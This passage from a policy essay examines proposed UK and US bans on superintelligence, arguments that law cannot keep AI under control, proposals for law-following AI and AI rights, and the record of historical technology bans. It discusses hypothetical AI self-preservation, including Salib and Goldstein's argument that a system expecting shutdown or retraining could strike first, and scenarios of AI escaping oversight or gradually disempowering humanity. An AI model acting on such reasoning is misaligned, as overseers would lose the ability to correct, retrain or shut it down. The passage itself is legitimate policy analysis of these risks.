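A person could also commit the offence through "reckless disregard". The prosecution would have to show a substantial risk that the work could develop or facilitate superintelligence, and that the developer either failed to consider the risk properly or went ahead when a reasonable person with the same knowledge would have stopped. The court would presume a substantial risk if the work had materially improved a listed skill. Ignoring the official precautions would normally be enough to prove recklessness if the failure was connected with the risk. A court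 would give credit for extra precautions against creating a superintelligence, but not for plans to manage one afterwards.

An individual could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, with further daily fines if it carried on. After a conviction, the court would also confiscate the model, its training data and the related hardware, and would normally order them destroyed. The same penalties would apply to automated AI research. Junior staff could also be liable, because anyone who took part in another person's offence would be treated as having committed it. An employee would have a defence only by showing that they did not intend to take part in prohibited work, could not reasonably have known about it, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it.

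Parts of the draft are too loosely worded for penalties this severe. The draft defines a "material" improvement as one that an expert would consider meaningful, but only for the section on precautions. The main offence uses the same phrase and refers to a section that does not define it. The fine for ignoring precautions refers to a subsection that creates no offence. Parliament could easily correct both mistakes. It would be harder to deal with disagreement among experts about whether an improvement is meaningful, which could determine whether someone loses their liberty.

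The draft also binds the Crown, so the armed forces and intelligence services would have to obey it. This makes sense for a machine that nobody can control, but less sense for cyberattack, where a state may want a controllable system to test its own defences. Karchevskyi and colleagues' warning about disarming the law-abiding is persuasive in that case.

More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement. The government refused, saying the bill was not the right approach, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. It gave a more specific objection to a related proposal, a legal power to switch off dangerous AI in an emergency. It argued that blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if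 the model remained available or others developed it elsewhere, according to a BBC report reposted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). That objection would also apply to a purely national ban, and the bill's supporters partly accept it, since the draft would require ministers to seek a worldwide ban.

The government said in a parliamentary answer on Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* page that people must take the possibility of superintelligence seriously. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that the government was considering narrower measures on national security. The Commons had set 13 November for the bill's second reading, its first full debate, but bills without government support rarely become law. On 18 November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for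 growth* (2026) listed a "power to stop" among the gaps in Britain's AI safeguards.

### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. Under their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a system is superintelligent if it meets either of two definitions. The first covers systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" in "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems able to plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

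The second definition resembles the British one, but the first compares AI with people and is much broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence. A ban on AI that can "match" human performance would also cover artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes as theoretical AI that could equal human reasoning. The sponsors have not described the ban consistently. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) quoted Sanders as defining superintelligence as a mind "smarter than any human" that can operate beyond human control. The Associated Press, in Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), described the bill as covering systems that exceed human cognitive ability. The word "match" could determine whether the ban applies to future systems or to some that companies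 already sell.

Casar has publicly responded to worries about the bill's breadth by saying that it would not pause all AI, and he has said he is excited about possible medical breakthroughs. This reassures the makers of specialised systems but leaves unclear where human-level AI ends and superintelligence begins. Aguirre defends the broad wording better. He wants to forbid AGI too, because he expects machines that match people at AI research to improve themselves quickly. If he is right, a ban that began only above human level would come too late. This is a serious argument for banning AGI, and legislators who accept it should state in the bill's title that it bans AGI.

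The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before development and obtain approval before public release. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty".

Some employees of AI companies support the bill. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking for himself, told the Associated Press that the most likely outcome of the current path was an existential catastrophe. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which shares the sponsors' concern, praised them but called for "a more measured approach". The bill has little chance of passing in the Republican-controlled Congress, and President Trump describes AI as a race that America must win.

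### Three systems under the two bills

A leading general-purpose model of late 2026 would probably not be a superintelligence under the British definition, because it probably could not seriously damage national security by defeating or evading the state. But the wording leaves room for doubt, because a system qualifies if it can "circumvent" just the police and serious damage could follow, and the definition does not require it to act without human help. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, which Sobel also supported, used a narrower definition that required a system to be able to compromise national security autonomously, escape human oversight and upend international stability. Few people would say that any current model can do all three.

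The American summary is much more likely to cover the same model, but it does not specify whether "human" means a typical person or the best person in each field. Aguirre wrote in early 2025 that general-purpose systems had matched typical humans in a wide variety of tasks, and models have improved greatly since. If the comparison is with a typical person, the best current models would already be illegal superintelligences, and the new department would supervise their destruction. They may not be illegal if the comparison is with the best person in each field, since even a model that proves famous conjectures can be worse than an expert at other work. Aguirre raises the same difficulty about "human-level AI" when he asks which humans and which abilities the term refers to.

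A narrow scientific system, such as a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, is legal under both definitions because it is superhuman at only one task and cannot threaten the state or match people across many fields. The British draft could still affect two other kinds of narrow system. One that designed dangerous toxins by itself would have a restricted skill, and one that designed AI chips with little human approval could count as automated AI research, because the draft includes specialised hardware in that category. The American bill might also cover the toxin-designing system, since Roll Call reports that it bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to help design chemical or biological weapons. Another such characteristic is the capacity to deceive humans, which, read literally, would cover almost any fluent chatbot.

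The difference is clearest for a model that improves at cyberattack. Once the Home Secretary had listed the skill, a British developer who deliberately trained a model to break into networks without human help would commit an offence carrying a life sentence, even if the customers were companies testing their own security. If the improvement was a side effect of general training, the court would presume a substantial risk, and the verdict would depend on whether the developer had acted reasonably.

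That presumption would apply very often. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, told Parliament that the length of cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most recent models had substantially exceeded the trend. That rate amounts to more than a fivefold increase in a year. Almost every new leading model would therefore show a material improvement, and its developer would depend on a jury's view of what was reasonable. In practice, a draft meant to ban a future machine would put most British work on more capable general-purpose AI under threat of prosecution.

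Its supporters might welcome that result, since they think this work leads to superintelligence. The American summary is less strict about the same model. It lists unauthorised cyberattack among the dangerous capabilities that the department would monitor and have removed, so improvement alone would not make the developer a criminal, though the developer could still be breaking the pause on advanced AI. Both bills would restrict much that is legal today. Whether a government could enforce them, particularly against foreign developers, is a separate question.

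### Changes that children inherit

Aguirre warns that superintelligence would be a second species and eventually a replacement for humanity. Two decades earlier, the legal scholars George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi made a similar argument about genetics. *Protecting the Endangered Human* (2002) proposed a worldwide treaty against reproductive cloning and heritable genome editing, which they feared would create a new, "posthuman" species. Posthumans might regard ordinary people as inferiors to enslave or kill, and ordinary people might attack first in self-defence, so they described such experiments as potential weapons of mass destruction. They also thought that only a body representing everyone, not a scientist or company, had the right to decide for the whole species.

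Their treaty would have required states to make it a crime to start a pregnancy with a cloned embryo, or with an embryo or reproductive cells carrying deliberate heritable changes. This ban is more clearly drafted than either AI bill, because starting a pregnancy is a definite act and a court would not have to decide whether the parents wanted treatment or enhancement. But it would also cover parents who only want to spare their children a fatal disease.

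The prediction of war between species is the weakest part of the argument. The philosopher Nick Bostrom replied in *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) that enhancement would more probably produce a continuum of people with different modifications than two separate groups. Heritable changes are also easier to reverse than the loss of control over a superintelligence. A child cannot undo a choice made before she was born, but the change spreads through a population only over generations, which gives a society decades to notice a mistake and stop repeating it. Annas, Andrews and Isasi make a good case that one laboratory should not make such decisions alone, but a weaker case that a single violation could endanger humanity.

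In *Our Posthuman Future* (2002), the political scientist Francis Fukuyama argued that people have equal rights because they share a human nature, a complex whole that includes reason, moral choice and emotion. If biotechnology changed that nature, and changed it more for some families than for others, the belief in equal rights would lose its foundation. A critic can reply that people already differ greatly in intelligence and health without losing equal rights. Fukuyama's argument therefore holds only if engineered differences would be large or sharp enough to destroy respect for equal rights, which natural differences have not done.

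Fukuyama wanted to ban reproductive cloning but to regulate most other biotechnology, through agencies with the power to distinguish treatment from enhancement. He knew that philosophers could blur this distinction, but argued that regulators routinely make equally difficult ones. He also rejected the idea that nobody can stop technology, comparing imperfect bans to the law against murder, which people also break.

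In *The Future of Human Nature* (2001, English translation 2003), the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected to genetic enhancement because of its effect on the child. He compared it with upbringing. A daughter whose parents push her towards music can argue with them, reject their plans and eventually free herself from their influence. If they chose her genes to make her musical, she cannot contest their intention in the same way, because it is part of her body. Habermas thought that she might then no longer see herself as the sole author of her life, or as the equal of the people who designed her. He would allow changes that prevent extreme suffering, since parents can reasonably assume that the child would consent to them, which they cannot assume about musical talent.

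One objection is that nobody chooses her own genes, and the same girl might have been born musical by chance. Habermas replies that parents who select her genes are acting on a plan for her life, whereas chance involves no plan. This is persuasive if the parents aimed at a particular career, but much less so if they gave her a better memory or resistance to infection, which would help her in almost any life she chose. His argument also gives little reason to oppose enhancements that adults choose for themselves, since a woman who gets a memory implant is both the designer and the person who lives with the result.

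## The case that law cannot keep control, or should not try

Supporters and opponents of bans both expect law to keep humans in control, but disagree about which laws would do it. Other writers doubt that any law could. Some think people might lose control without anyone breaking a law, or that law would have to bind AI systems directly. Others think control is the wrong aim.

### Law that comes too late

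Vinge thought progress would continue even if every government feared it, because automation brings such large economic and military advantages that a country that forbids it lets someone else get it first. Karchevskyi and colleagues quote him as predicting "the inadequacy of all human laws", but this wording looks like the product of translation into another language and back. One version of his essay, *Technological Singularity*, has "a throwing-away of all the human rules", by which he meant that people's old models of the world would stop working.

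Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi reject Vinge's account entirely in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026). They trace it to 1990s science fiction and call its continuing influence a scandal. But the worry that AI will develop faster than the law can adapt does not depend on Vinge's account.

Yampolskiy (2020), in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that nobody could fully control a superintelligence, whatever the law required. He gives the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. A car that takes orders literally stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. One that allows for what the passenger probably meant pulls over at the first safe place, and a better-informed one drives on to a rest stop. A fourth car stops at a gym without any order, because it calculates that the passenger would benefit from exercise. The first car is dangerous,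 and the passenger no longer controls the fourth. Yampolskiy thinks the designs in between all give up some safety or some control.

He also offers a short proof that no machine can follow every order. If someone orders a machine to disobey, it fails to follow that order whether it obeys or disobeys. This is true but establishes little. No soldier could follow that order either, and armies still function. Overseers need a machine that reliably stops when they tell it to, and the proof does not rule that out.

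Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky's objection that "impossible" is a claim about every design anyone could ever think of, which a single counterexample would refute. Yampolskiy replies that nobody has shown the problem to be solvable even in principle, and that partial safety is not enough when human survival is at stake. This is a good reason to be cautious about building superintelligence, but not to give up on law, because a legislature can still try to control the people who would build the machine even if nobody can control the machine itself.

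Law can also come too late. A technology is easy to steer only before anyone knows its effects, a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma. Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) gives the example of leaded petrol. By the time the harm from lead became a serious public issue, manufacturers had designed engines and refineries around leaded petrol, so removing the lead meant changing both.

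Legislators may already have warnings about AI. People described loss of control decades before anyone could build a system capable of it, and developers have had early incidents. But experts disagree about how to read these warnings, so legislators may act as slowly as if they had none. Meanwhile, AI systems become harder to change, because once hospitals, banks and ministries rely on a system, switching it off is itself harmful.

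Collingridge still saw some hope of control, and he advised decision-makers to prefer technologies whose mistakes are easy to find and correct. A drug that wears off overnight meets that standard easily, an implant that a surgeon can remove meets it less well, and a superintelligence that resists correction does not meet it at all. His advice implies that legislators should worry less about how risky a technology looks and more about whether people could still abandon it.

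### Losing control without breaking the law

People could also keep all their legal powers but find that they no longer achieve much. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen without AI systems rebelling or suddenly becoming more capable. Elections and consumer choice are the visible reasons institutions serve people, but they think it may matter more that governments and companies need people. Workers have received about 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of GDP. A government that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and clerks has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing.

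If AI did the work, a state would no longer need its citizens' taxes, and so would lose a reason to look after them. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to a rentier state, which gets its revenue from oil or similar sources and can neglect its citizens because it needs little tax from them. A state funded by taxes on AI companies would be in much the same position. It would also have less to fear from its own forces, because human soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd and autonomous weapons might never do so.

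Humans could lose control of AI without anyone breaking the law. Suppose an insurance company replaces its claims staff with AI because its competitors have done so. The government taxes the company's profits to support the former staff, and replaces its own tax inspectors with AI too. The army buys autonomous drones because a rival state has them. Busy members of parliament ask an AI system to draft bills and explain existing law. All of these decisions are lawful, most are sensible, and voters may well approve of them. Courts judge particular acts by particular people, so a prosecutor would have nobody to charge for harm that comes from thousands of individually harmless acts.

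Voters might notice and demand protection, as they often have when markets harmed them, but Kulveit and colleagues reply that protection can move the problem elsewhere. If the state supports its citizens with taxes on AI, they are safer from the market but depend on a state that no longer needs them. Companies that grow rich on AI can spend money to influence politics and public opinion, and a country that holds back on AI may fall behind those that do not.

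The comparison with rentier states offers useful but mixed evidence. Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and remains a democracy, probably because it was one before it found oil. Established institutions can apparently outlast the needs that produced them. But Norway still needs its citizens to work, pay tax and serve in the army, so it does not show what would happen in a state without those needs. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they also assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption is questionable because mass unemployment could provoke a political reaction strong enough to slow AI down.

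Kulveit and colleagues do see a use for law, and suggest compulsory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI's ownership of assets and progressive taxes on the revenue it generates. They expect such rules to be mostly "stopgaps", because companies will try harder to get around a rule the more money it costs them. They also want governments to measure the loss of human influence, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how complex legislation has become. This would partly solve the problem of having nobody to charge, because a legislature could have stricter rules take effect when a measure crosses a threshold, without waiting for someone to commit a wrong.

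### Duties and rights for AI systems

As AI systems take over more of the work of business and government, rules addressed only to people will cover less of what happens. Karchevskyi and colleagues would eventually address rules to the machines as well. They accept that present robots only follow programs, but argue that a complex enough system could have a will. Just as a bicycle can carry a rider although none of its parts can, they think a machine might make real choices although each of its parts follows a program. They want courts for disputes between robots, and "mixed justice" for disputes between robots and people.

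The bicycle example shows that a whole can do what its parts cannot, but it does not show that any machine has a will. It is also unclear how robot judges would keep humans in control. Karchevskyi and colleagues themselves warn that an algorithm trained on past judgments could recommend prison for poor defendants, then learn from its own recommendations and become harsher. People who could not follow a robot court's reasoning would have little chance of correcting such an error.

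Chesterman has a more practical objection to treating AI as a legal person. A court that looks behind a company will find the people who make it up, but behind an AI "person" it might find only an empty account and a manufacturer who insists that the AI should pay.

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) avoid this difficulty in *Law-Following AI* by proposing duties for AI systems without necessarily making them legal persons. Developers would have to design AI agents used in high-stakes work, such as government, so that they refuse to break core parts of criminal and constitutional law, even if their owners order them to. Older proposals involved translating statutes into computer code, but O'Keefe and colleagues point out that current models can read and reason about ordinary legal language, so developers could train them to follow laws as they stand.

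A duty on AI systems to obey the law could restore some of the protection that Kulveit and colleagues expect automation to remove. A law-following police drone would refuse an illegal order to break up an election rally, as a human officer might. But the duty would have no effect unless somebody built obedience into the machine, as Gervais argues, and developers cannot yet make AI systems follow any rule with complete reliability. A bad government could also change the law before giving the order. The best reply is that a state can test the systems it buys and reject those that fail. Testing would help against a rogue official, but not against gradual disempowerment, in which everybody obeys the law.

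*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2024) proposes giving some AI systems rights, mainly to protect people. It argues that people would want to switch off or retrain a capable system whose goals conflicted with theirs, and that a system that could foresee this would have reason to strike first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each side gets 3 if both hold back. If only one strikes, it gets 5 and the other gets nothing, and if both strike, each gets 1. In this prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by striking whatever the other does, so both strike and get 1 instead of 3.

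Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to own property, make contracts and sue for certain harms. A system that can keep what it earns benefits from working for people, who also benefit from its work. If trade is worth another 3 to each side as long as neither strikes, holding back together brings each side 6, which beats the 5 from a successful strike. Fear could still lead to conflict, because a side that expects an attack gets 1 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. But the two sides can start with small deals that are worthwhile in themselves and build up from there. A right not to be switched off would do less on its own, because people could profit by breaking it and the system could predict that they would.

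The result depends on how much AI systems need people. If trade were worth only 1 to the system, holding back would bring it 4, and striking would again bring it more. Salib and Goldstein appeal to comparative advantage, the economic principle that even someone who is better at everything can gain by leaving some work to others. But this gain need not exceed the value of the land and energy that people use. Property rights would also let AI systems outbid people for those resources, which is one of the ways Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose power. Such rights might therefore make a sudden attack less likely but speed up gradual disempowerment.

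Some American states have enacted laws denying personhood to AI, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. These laws also deny personhood to animals and parts of the natural environment, so they were not only a response to AI. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would go further by declaring AI systems nonsentient and barring them from owning property, marrying or running a company.

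Laws like these obstruct Salib and Goldstein's plan, but a duty to build law-following systems could probably coexist with them because it doesn't require personhood. The laws may also be easier to avoid than they look. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that someone could set up an American limited liability company and leave an AI system in charge of it. The system could then use the company's property and contracts without being a legal person itself.

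### The right to change one's own body

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish researcher and transhumanist, objects to controlling other people's bodies, whether or not law could do it. In *Morphological Freedom* (2001), he starts from rights that most people accept. A right to life means little without the freedom to pursue happiness in one's own way, and that freedom means little without a right to one's own body. If someone's idea of a good life involves a different body, he argues, the same freedom covers changing it. He claims only a right against interference, so nobody else has to pay for the change or carry it out. The right also protects people who want no change, such as a deaf person who refuses a cochlear implant.

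Karchevskyi and colleagues, who cite Sandberg at second hand, report that he gives this right to every "non-disabled person". The phrase is probably a mistranslation of a legal term for people competent to make their own decisions. Taken literally, it would remove protection from many of the people who most often face pressure to change.

One objection is that a right to enhance oneself can put pressure on everyone else to do so. Tzimas raises a deeper objection, that a legal order centred on humans could not survive if nobody could clearly tell what was human and what was not. Human rights treaties protect every member of the "human family" without defining it, so if enough people chose to enhance themselves, their choices could weaken the rights that Sandberg starts from.

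Sandberg's supporters could answer that this is a reason to improve the definition rather than restrict what people do. A treaty could protect anyone born to human parents, whatever they later did to their bodies. This would cover adults with implants but not a mind copied into a computer.

### Should people hand decisions to AI?

Sandberg wants individuals to have more control over their own lives. In November 2026, a public dispute began over whether people should give up some control. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They argue that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, insisting on human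 decisions causes avoidable deaths. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, saying people should drive much less if statistics show that the cars are safer.

The article linked this view to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It quoted him as saying of life-critical cases, in a February interview, that "we really want to turn it over" to AI, and cited a 2024 essay in which he described one possible economy where AI systems distribute resources. It also mentioned an old company slide, disclosed in litigation, with the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box". But it reported his remark that people would want to stay in charge in many cases even if they made worse decisions. A spokesperson said that he had often argued for human control and that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

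Amodei replied the same day that he did not believe people should "surrender human free will" to AI and that it was absurd to suggest he did. Axios stood by its report. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reports his view that AI should remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. He compared the question to old arguments about autocracy, in which faster decisions would not justify giving up self-determination. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as calling the handover of governance to AI "a terrible idea". He said that automating particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, could save many lives, but he accepted that some uses might need limits, including AI that builds the next AI systems with too little supervision.

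The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks. Most of those remarks fit the distinction he drew, since making a safety-critical decision is not the same as governing a country. The passage about distributing resources fits less well, although he offered it as a possibility, not a plan. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements. The closest he came to finding contrary evidence was a slide from a 2023 company presentation, which he doubted had full corporate approval. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, called support for handover a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders, though those leaders' statements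 are better evidence about the company than about Amodei.

The stated positions of Amodei's rivals are close to his. Alexandr Wang of Meta rejected a "handover" of society to AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI also called the idea terrible. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that Amodei accused unnamed competitors of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) makes a similar criticism of Amodei, arguing that nobody voted for the attempt to build machines that replace people.

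Many of those who expect a handover do not seem to want it. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace humans as the driving force of society. *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (Harvard Crimson, 2026) quotes him as saying that people hold this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a developer at a large AI company who did not prefer this outcome but thought it much better than everyone dying.

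Believing that something is inevitable is not a reason to help it along. The argument from better decisions does give a reason, but its comparison with self-driving cars is weaker than it looks, because a passenger still chooses the destination and a government can take the cars off the road if they start to crash. People who let AI govern would no longer choose the goals, and they might be unable to take the power back. Supporters could reply that democracies already delegate important decisions, for instance to central banks, but a parliament can rewrite a central bank's mandate.

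Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task is therefore important but hard to write into law. A system that ranks patients for organ transplants completes a task and also decides who lives. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI systems could end up governing by taking on enough separate tasks, without anyone deciding to hand over government. A better legal test might be whether people could still take a decision back from the system. Mowshowitz's view suggests that no superintelligence would pass this test for long. He thinks that, apart from not building superintelligence, the proposed alternatives to handing over control are unstable or worse.

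## Have earlier bans on technologies held?

Not building superintelligence is a realistic option only if a ban on it would hold. Karchevskyi and colleagues believe that dangerous technology always spreads. Chesterman writes that prohibition alone "seldom halts technological diffusion", because the work may move underground or abroad, but he also cites the red lines against human cloning and biological and chemical weapons as positive examples.

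### What counts as holding

A ban can be judged by three standards. The strictest is absence, meaning that nobody makes or uses the technology. A ban can also lower use, so that fewer people or states have the technology than otherwise would, or delay the technology's spread. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) also treats success as a matter of degree. It reviews attempts to limit weapons from antiquity to the present and finds that even the most successful agreements had some violators, and that others held only until technology or politics changed.

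It is hard to confirm that a banned technology is absent, because violators hide it. Judging whether a ban has lowered a technology's use or delayed it requires guessing what would have happened without the ban. How much a ban must achieve depends on the danger. Lower use is a real success for landmines, but where one violation could cause a catastrophe, a ban must keep the technology absent or delay it for a long time.

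### Five bans

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol to phase them out. The treaty now has 198 parties and covers about 100 substances, according to IDOS's *World Ozone Day* (2025). *Lessons for COP30* puts the reduction in ozone-depleting substances at 98 per cent. *An International Climate Success Story* (Rooper, 2024) reports the first recorded fall in the atmospheric concentration of HCFCs, the less harmful substitutes that industry adopted as a stopgap.

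The ban also held after a serious violation. Emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned chemicals, rose after 2012. Scientists detected the rise in air samples and traced much of it to eastern China, and by 2019 emissions had fallen again.

Nuclear weapons are a harder test because they are so useful to the states that have them. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but today only nine do. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, forbids its members, except the five that had already tested one, to acquire them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left in 2003. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

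Nuclear weapons have spread much less than Kennedy feared, despite their enormous military value. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is only part of the reason. Kennedy was giving a warning rather than a careful forecast, and many countries that could have built a bomb relied on American protection instead. Limits on the largest existing arsenals have been less successful. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026, *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*).

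The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons. The Soviet Union helped sponsor it and then secretly expanded its own programme, partly through Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the programme until 1992.

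The convention therefore did not eliminate biological weapons. It probably reduced their use, since most states have no known programme, but the United States had renounced them in 1969, before the treaty existed. The Soviet case is also the best evidence for Karchevskyi and colleagues' warning that a ban disarms those who obey it. The Soviet deception seems to have brought little military advantage, probably because the other side still had nuclear weapons.

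The convention has no inspectors, and major powers blocked an attempt to add verification in 2001. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) attributes this to the variety of governments and companies involved, the spread of research skills around the world, and the fact that most of the research also has peaceful uses. All three also apply to AI.

The 1997 Ottawa treaty bans antipersonnel landmines. More than 160 states joined, and they destroyed over 50 million stockpiled mines, though the United States, Russia and China stayed out. The treaty reduced the use of mines, but it is weakening. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February, all citing the threat from Russia. Ukraine, which cannot leave under the treaty's terms during a war, announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations.

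The five states that left all border Russia, so mines would be more useful to them than to most members. They left lawfully, with six months' notice. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) examined treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and found that they mainly set out how a single state may leave, and that none set criteria for ending the whole treaty. A ban with an exit clause can therefore collapse through lawful withdrawals.

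The medieval ban on crossbows largely failed. According to Scharre and Lamberth, Pope Urban II forbade their use against Christians in 1097 and Innocent II repeated the ban in 1139, yet crossbows were in widespread use by the end of the century. Any delay the ban caused was therefore short. A likely reason for the ban was that a peasant with little training could kill an armoured knight, but this also gave kings a strong reason to hire crossbowmen.

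Japan's rulers restricted firearms far more successfully, without ever outlawing them. In 1607 the Tokugawa government ordered all gunsmiths to move to one city and get its approval before making guns. Two years later it began paying them salaries whether or not they made any. Firearms stayed scarce for about 250 years. Licensing and subsidy worked because one government controlled the suppliers and had little to fear from foreign armies. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japan's coastal cannons were more than 200 years old and no match for them.

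### Technologies that people gave up

A history of formal bans leaves out technologies that developers abandoned for other reasons. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas lists dozens of delays and cancellations in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up radiological "death dust", and nobody built a bomb proposed by the physicist Edward Teller that would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. States began or considered roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes, and most ended without a weapon. Maas has since described a longer list of about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need much more investigation.

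These cases refute the claim that people always build what they can, but they are weaker evidence that law can restrain technology. Many projects ended because of cost, bureaucratic rivalry or lack of interest. Maas finds that concern about risk, treaty commitments or public pressure were decisive in only a few. Even a mistaken belief in a ban could hold back a technology. English investors neglected mechanical sawmills for centuries because they thought Parliament had banned them.

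The research group AI Impacts looks for a narrower kind of restraint. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which someone could expect to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harm that would fall on others. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger has studied three. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*, summarises the results:

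| Technology | What people gave up | What held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Geoengineering, deliberately cooling the planet | Benefits of $1–10 trillion a year, at a cost of $1–10 billion | Opposition from scientists and activists, even to small experiments |
| Nuclear power | Tens of billions of dollars and thousands of lives a year in some countries | Bans, as in Italy, and safety rules that raised American construction costs tenfold |
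| Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers | Covid vaccines perhaps more than a month earlier | Medical ethics, which review boards enforce |

Only nuclear power faced outright legal bans, and only in some countries. In the other two cases, much of the restraint came from professional norms. Korzekwa mainly doubts whether anyone was really tempted, since most of the benefits would have gone to society at large. A drug company would not have earned trillions by ending the pandemic a month sooner, whereas AI companies expect to keep much more of the value they create. Restraint can also hold and still be a mistake. Korzekwa thinks public support for the present nuclear safety regime is badly misguided and that the regime has led to many deaths.

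Any count of past cases is likely to miss some abandoned technologies, because they leave fewer records than those that were built. The atomic bomb is well known, but a weapon that was never built may appear only in a footnote. Suppose developers seriously considered 100 dangerous technologies, built 60 and abandoned 40, and only 10 of the abandoned ones left a record. A historian would find 60 built out of 70 and conclude that developers build 86 per cent of the dangerous technologies they consider, when the true figure is 60 per cent.

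Secret violations cause the opposite error. A historian writing in 1985 could easily have counted the germ weapons ban as a success, because proof of the Soviet programme was still hidden. Some abandoned technologies would never have worked, so giving them up took no restraint. Maas warns that people assume this too readily, but it must sometimes be true. Nobody knows how large these errors are, so a reliable success rate for bans cannot be calculated from the record. But one good counterexample is enough to refute the claim that dangerous technology always spreads, and nuclear weapons are probably one.

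### Whether treaties achieve their aims

The first systematic review of treaties' effects is discouraging. Steven Hoffman led the ten-year project, and he and his co-authors published the results in the journal PNAS in 2022. They searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 statistical evaluations of treaties, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 of the evaluations gave enough detail to combine, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, as co-author Mathieu Poirier explained in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

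Treaties on trade and finance consistently achieved their aims, whether or not they had enforcement mechanisms. Treaties on security, the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters and the sea had no significant effect in the intended direction. Among these treaties, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design choice associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties negotiated by fewer countries also seemed to do better.

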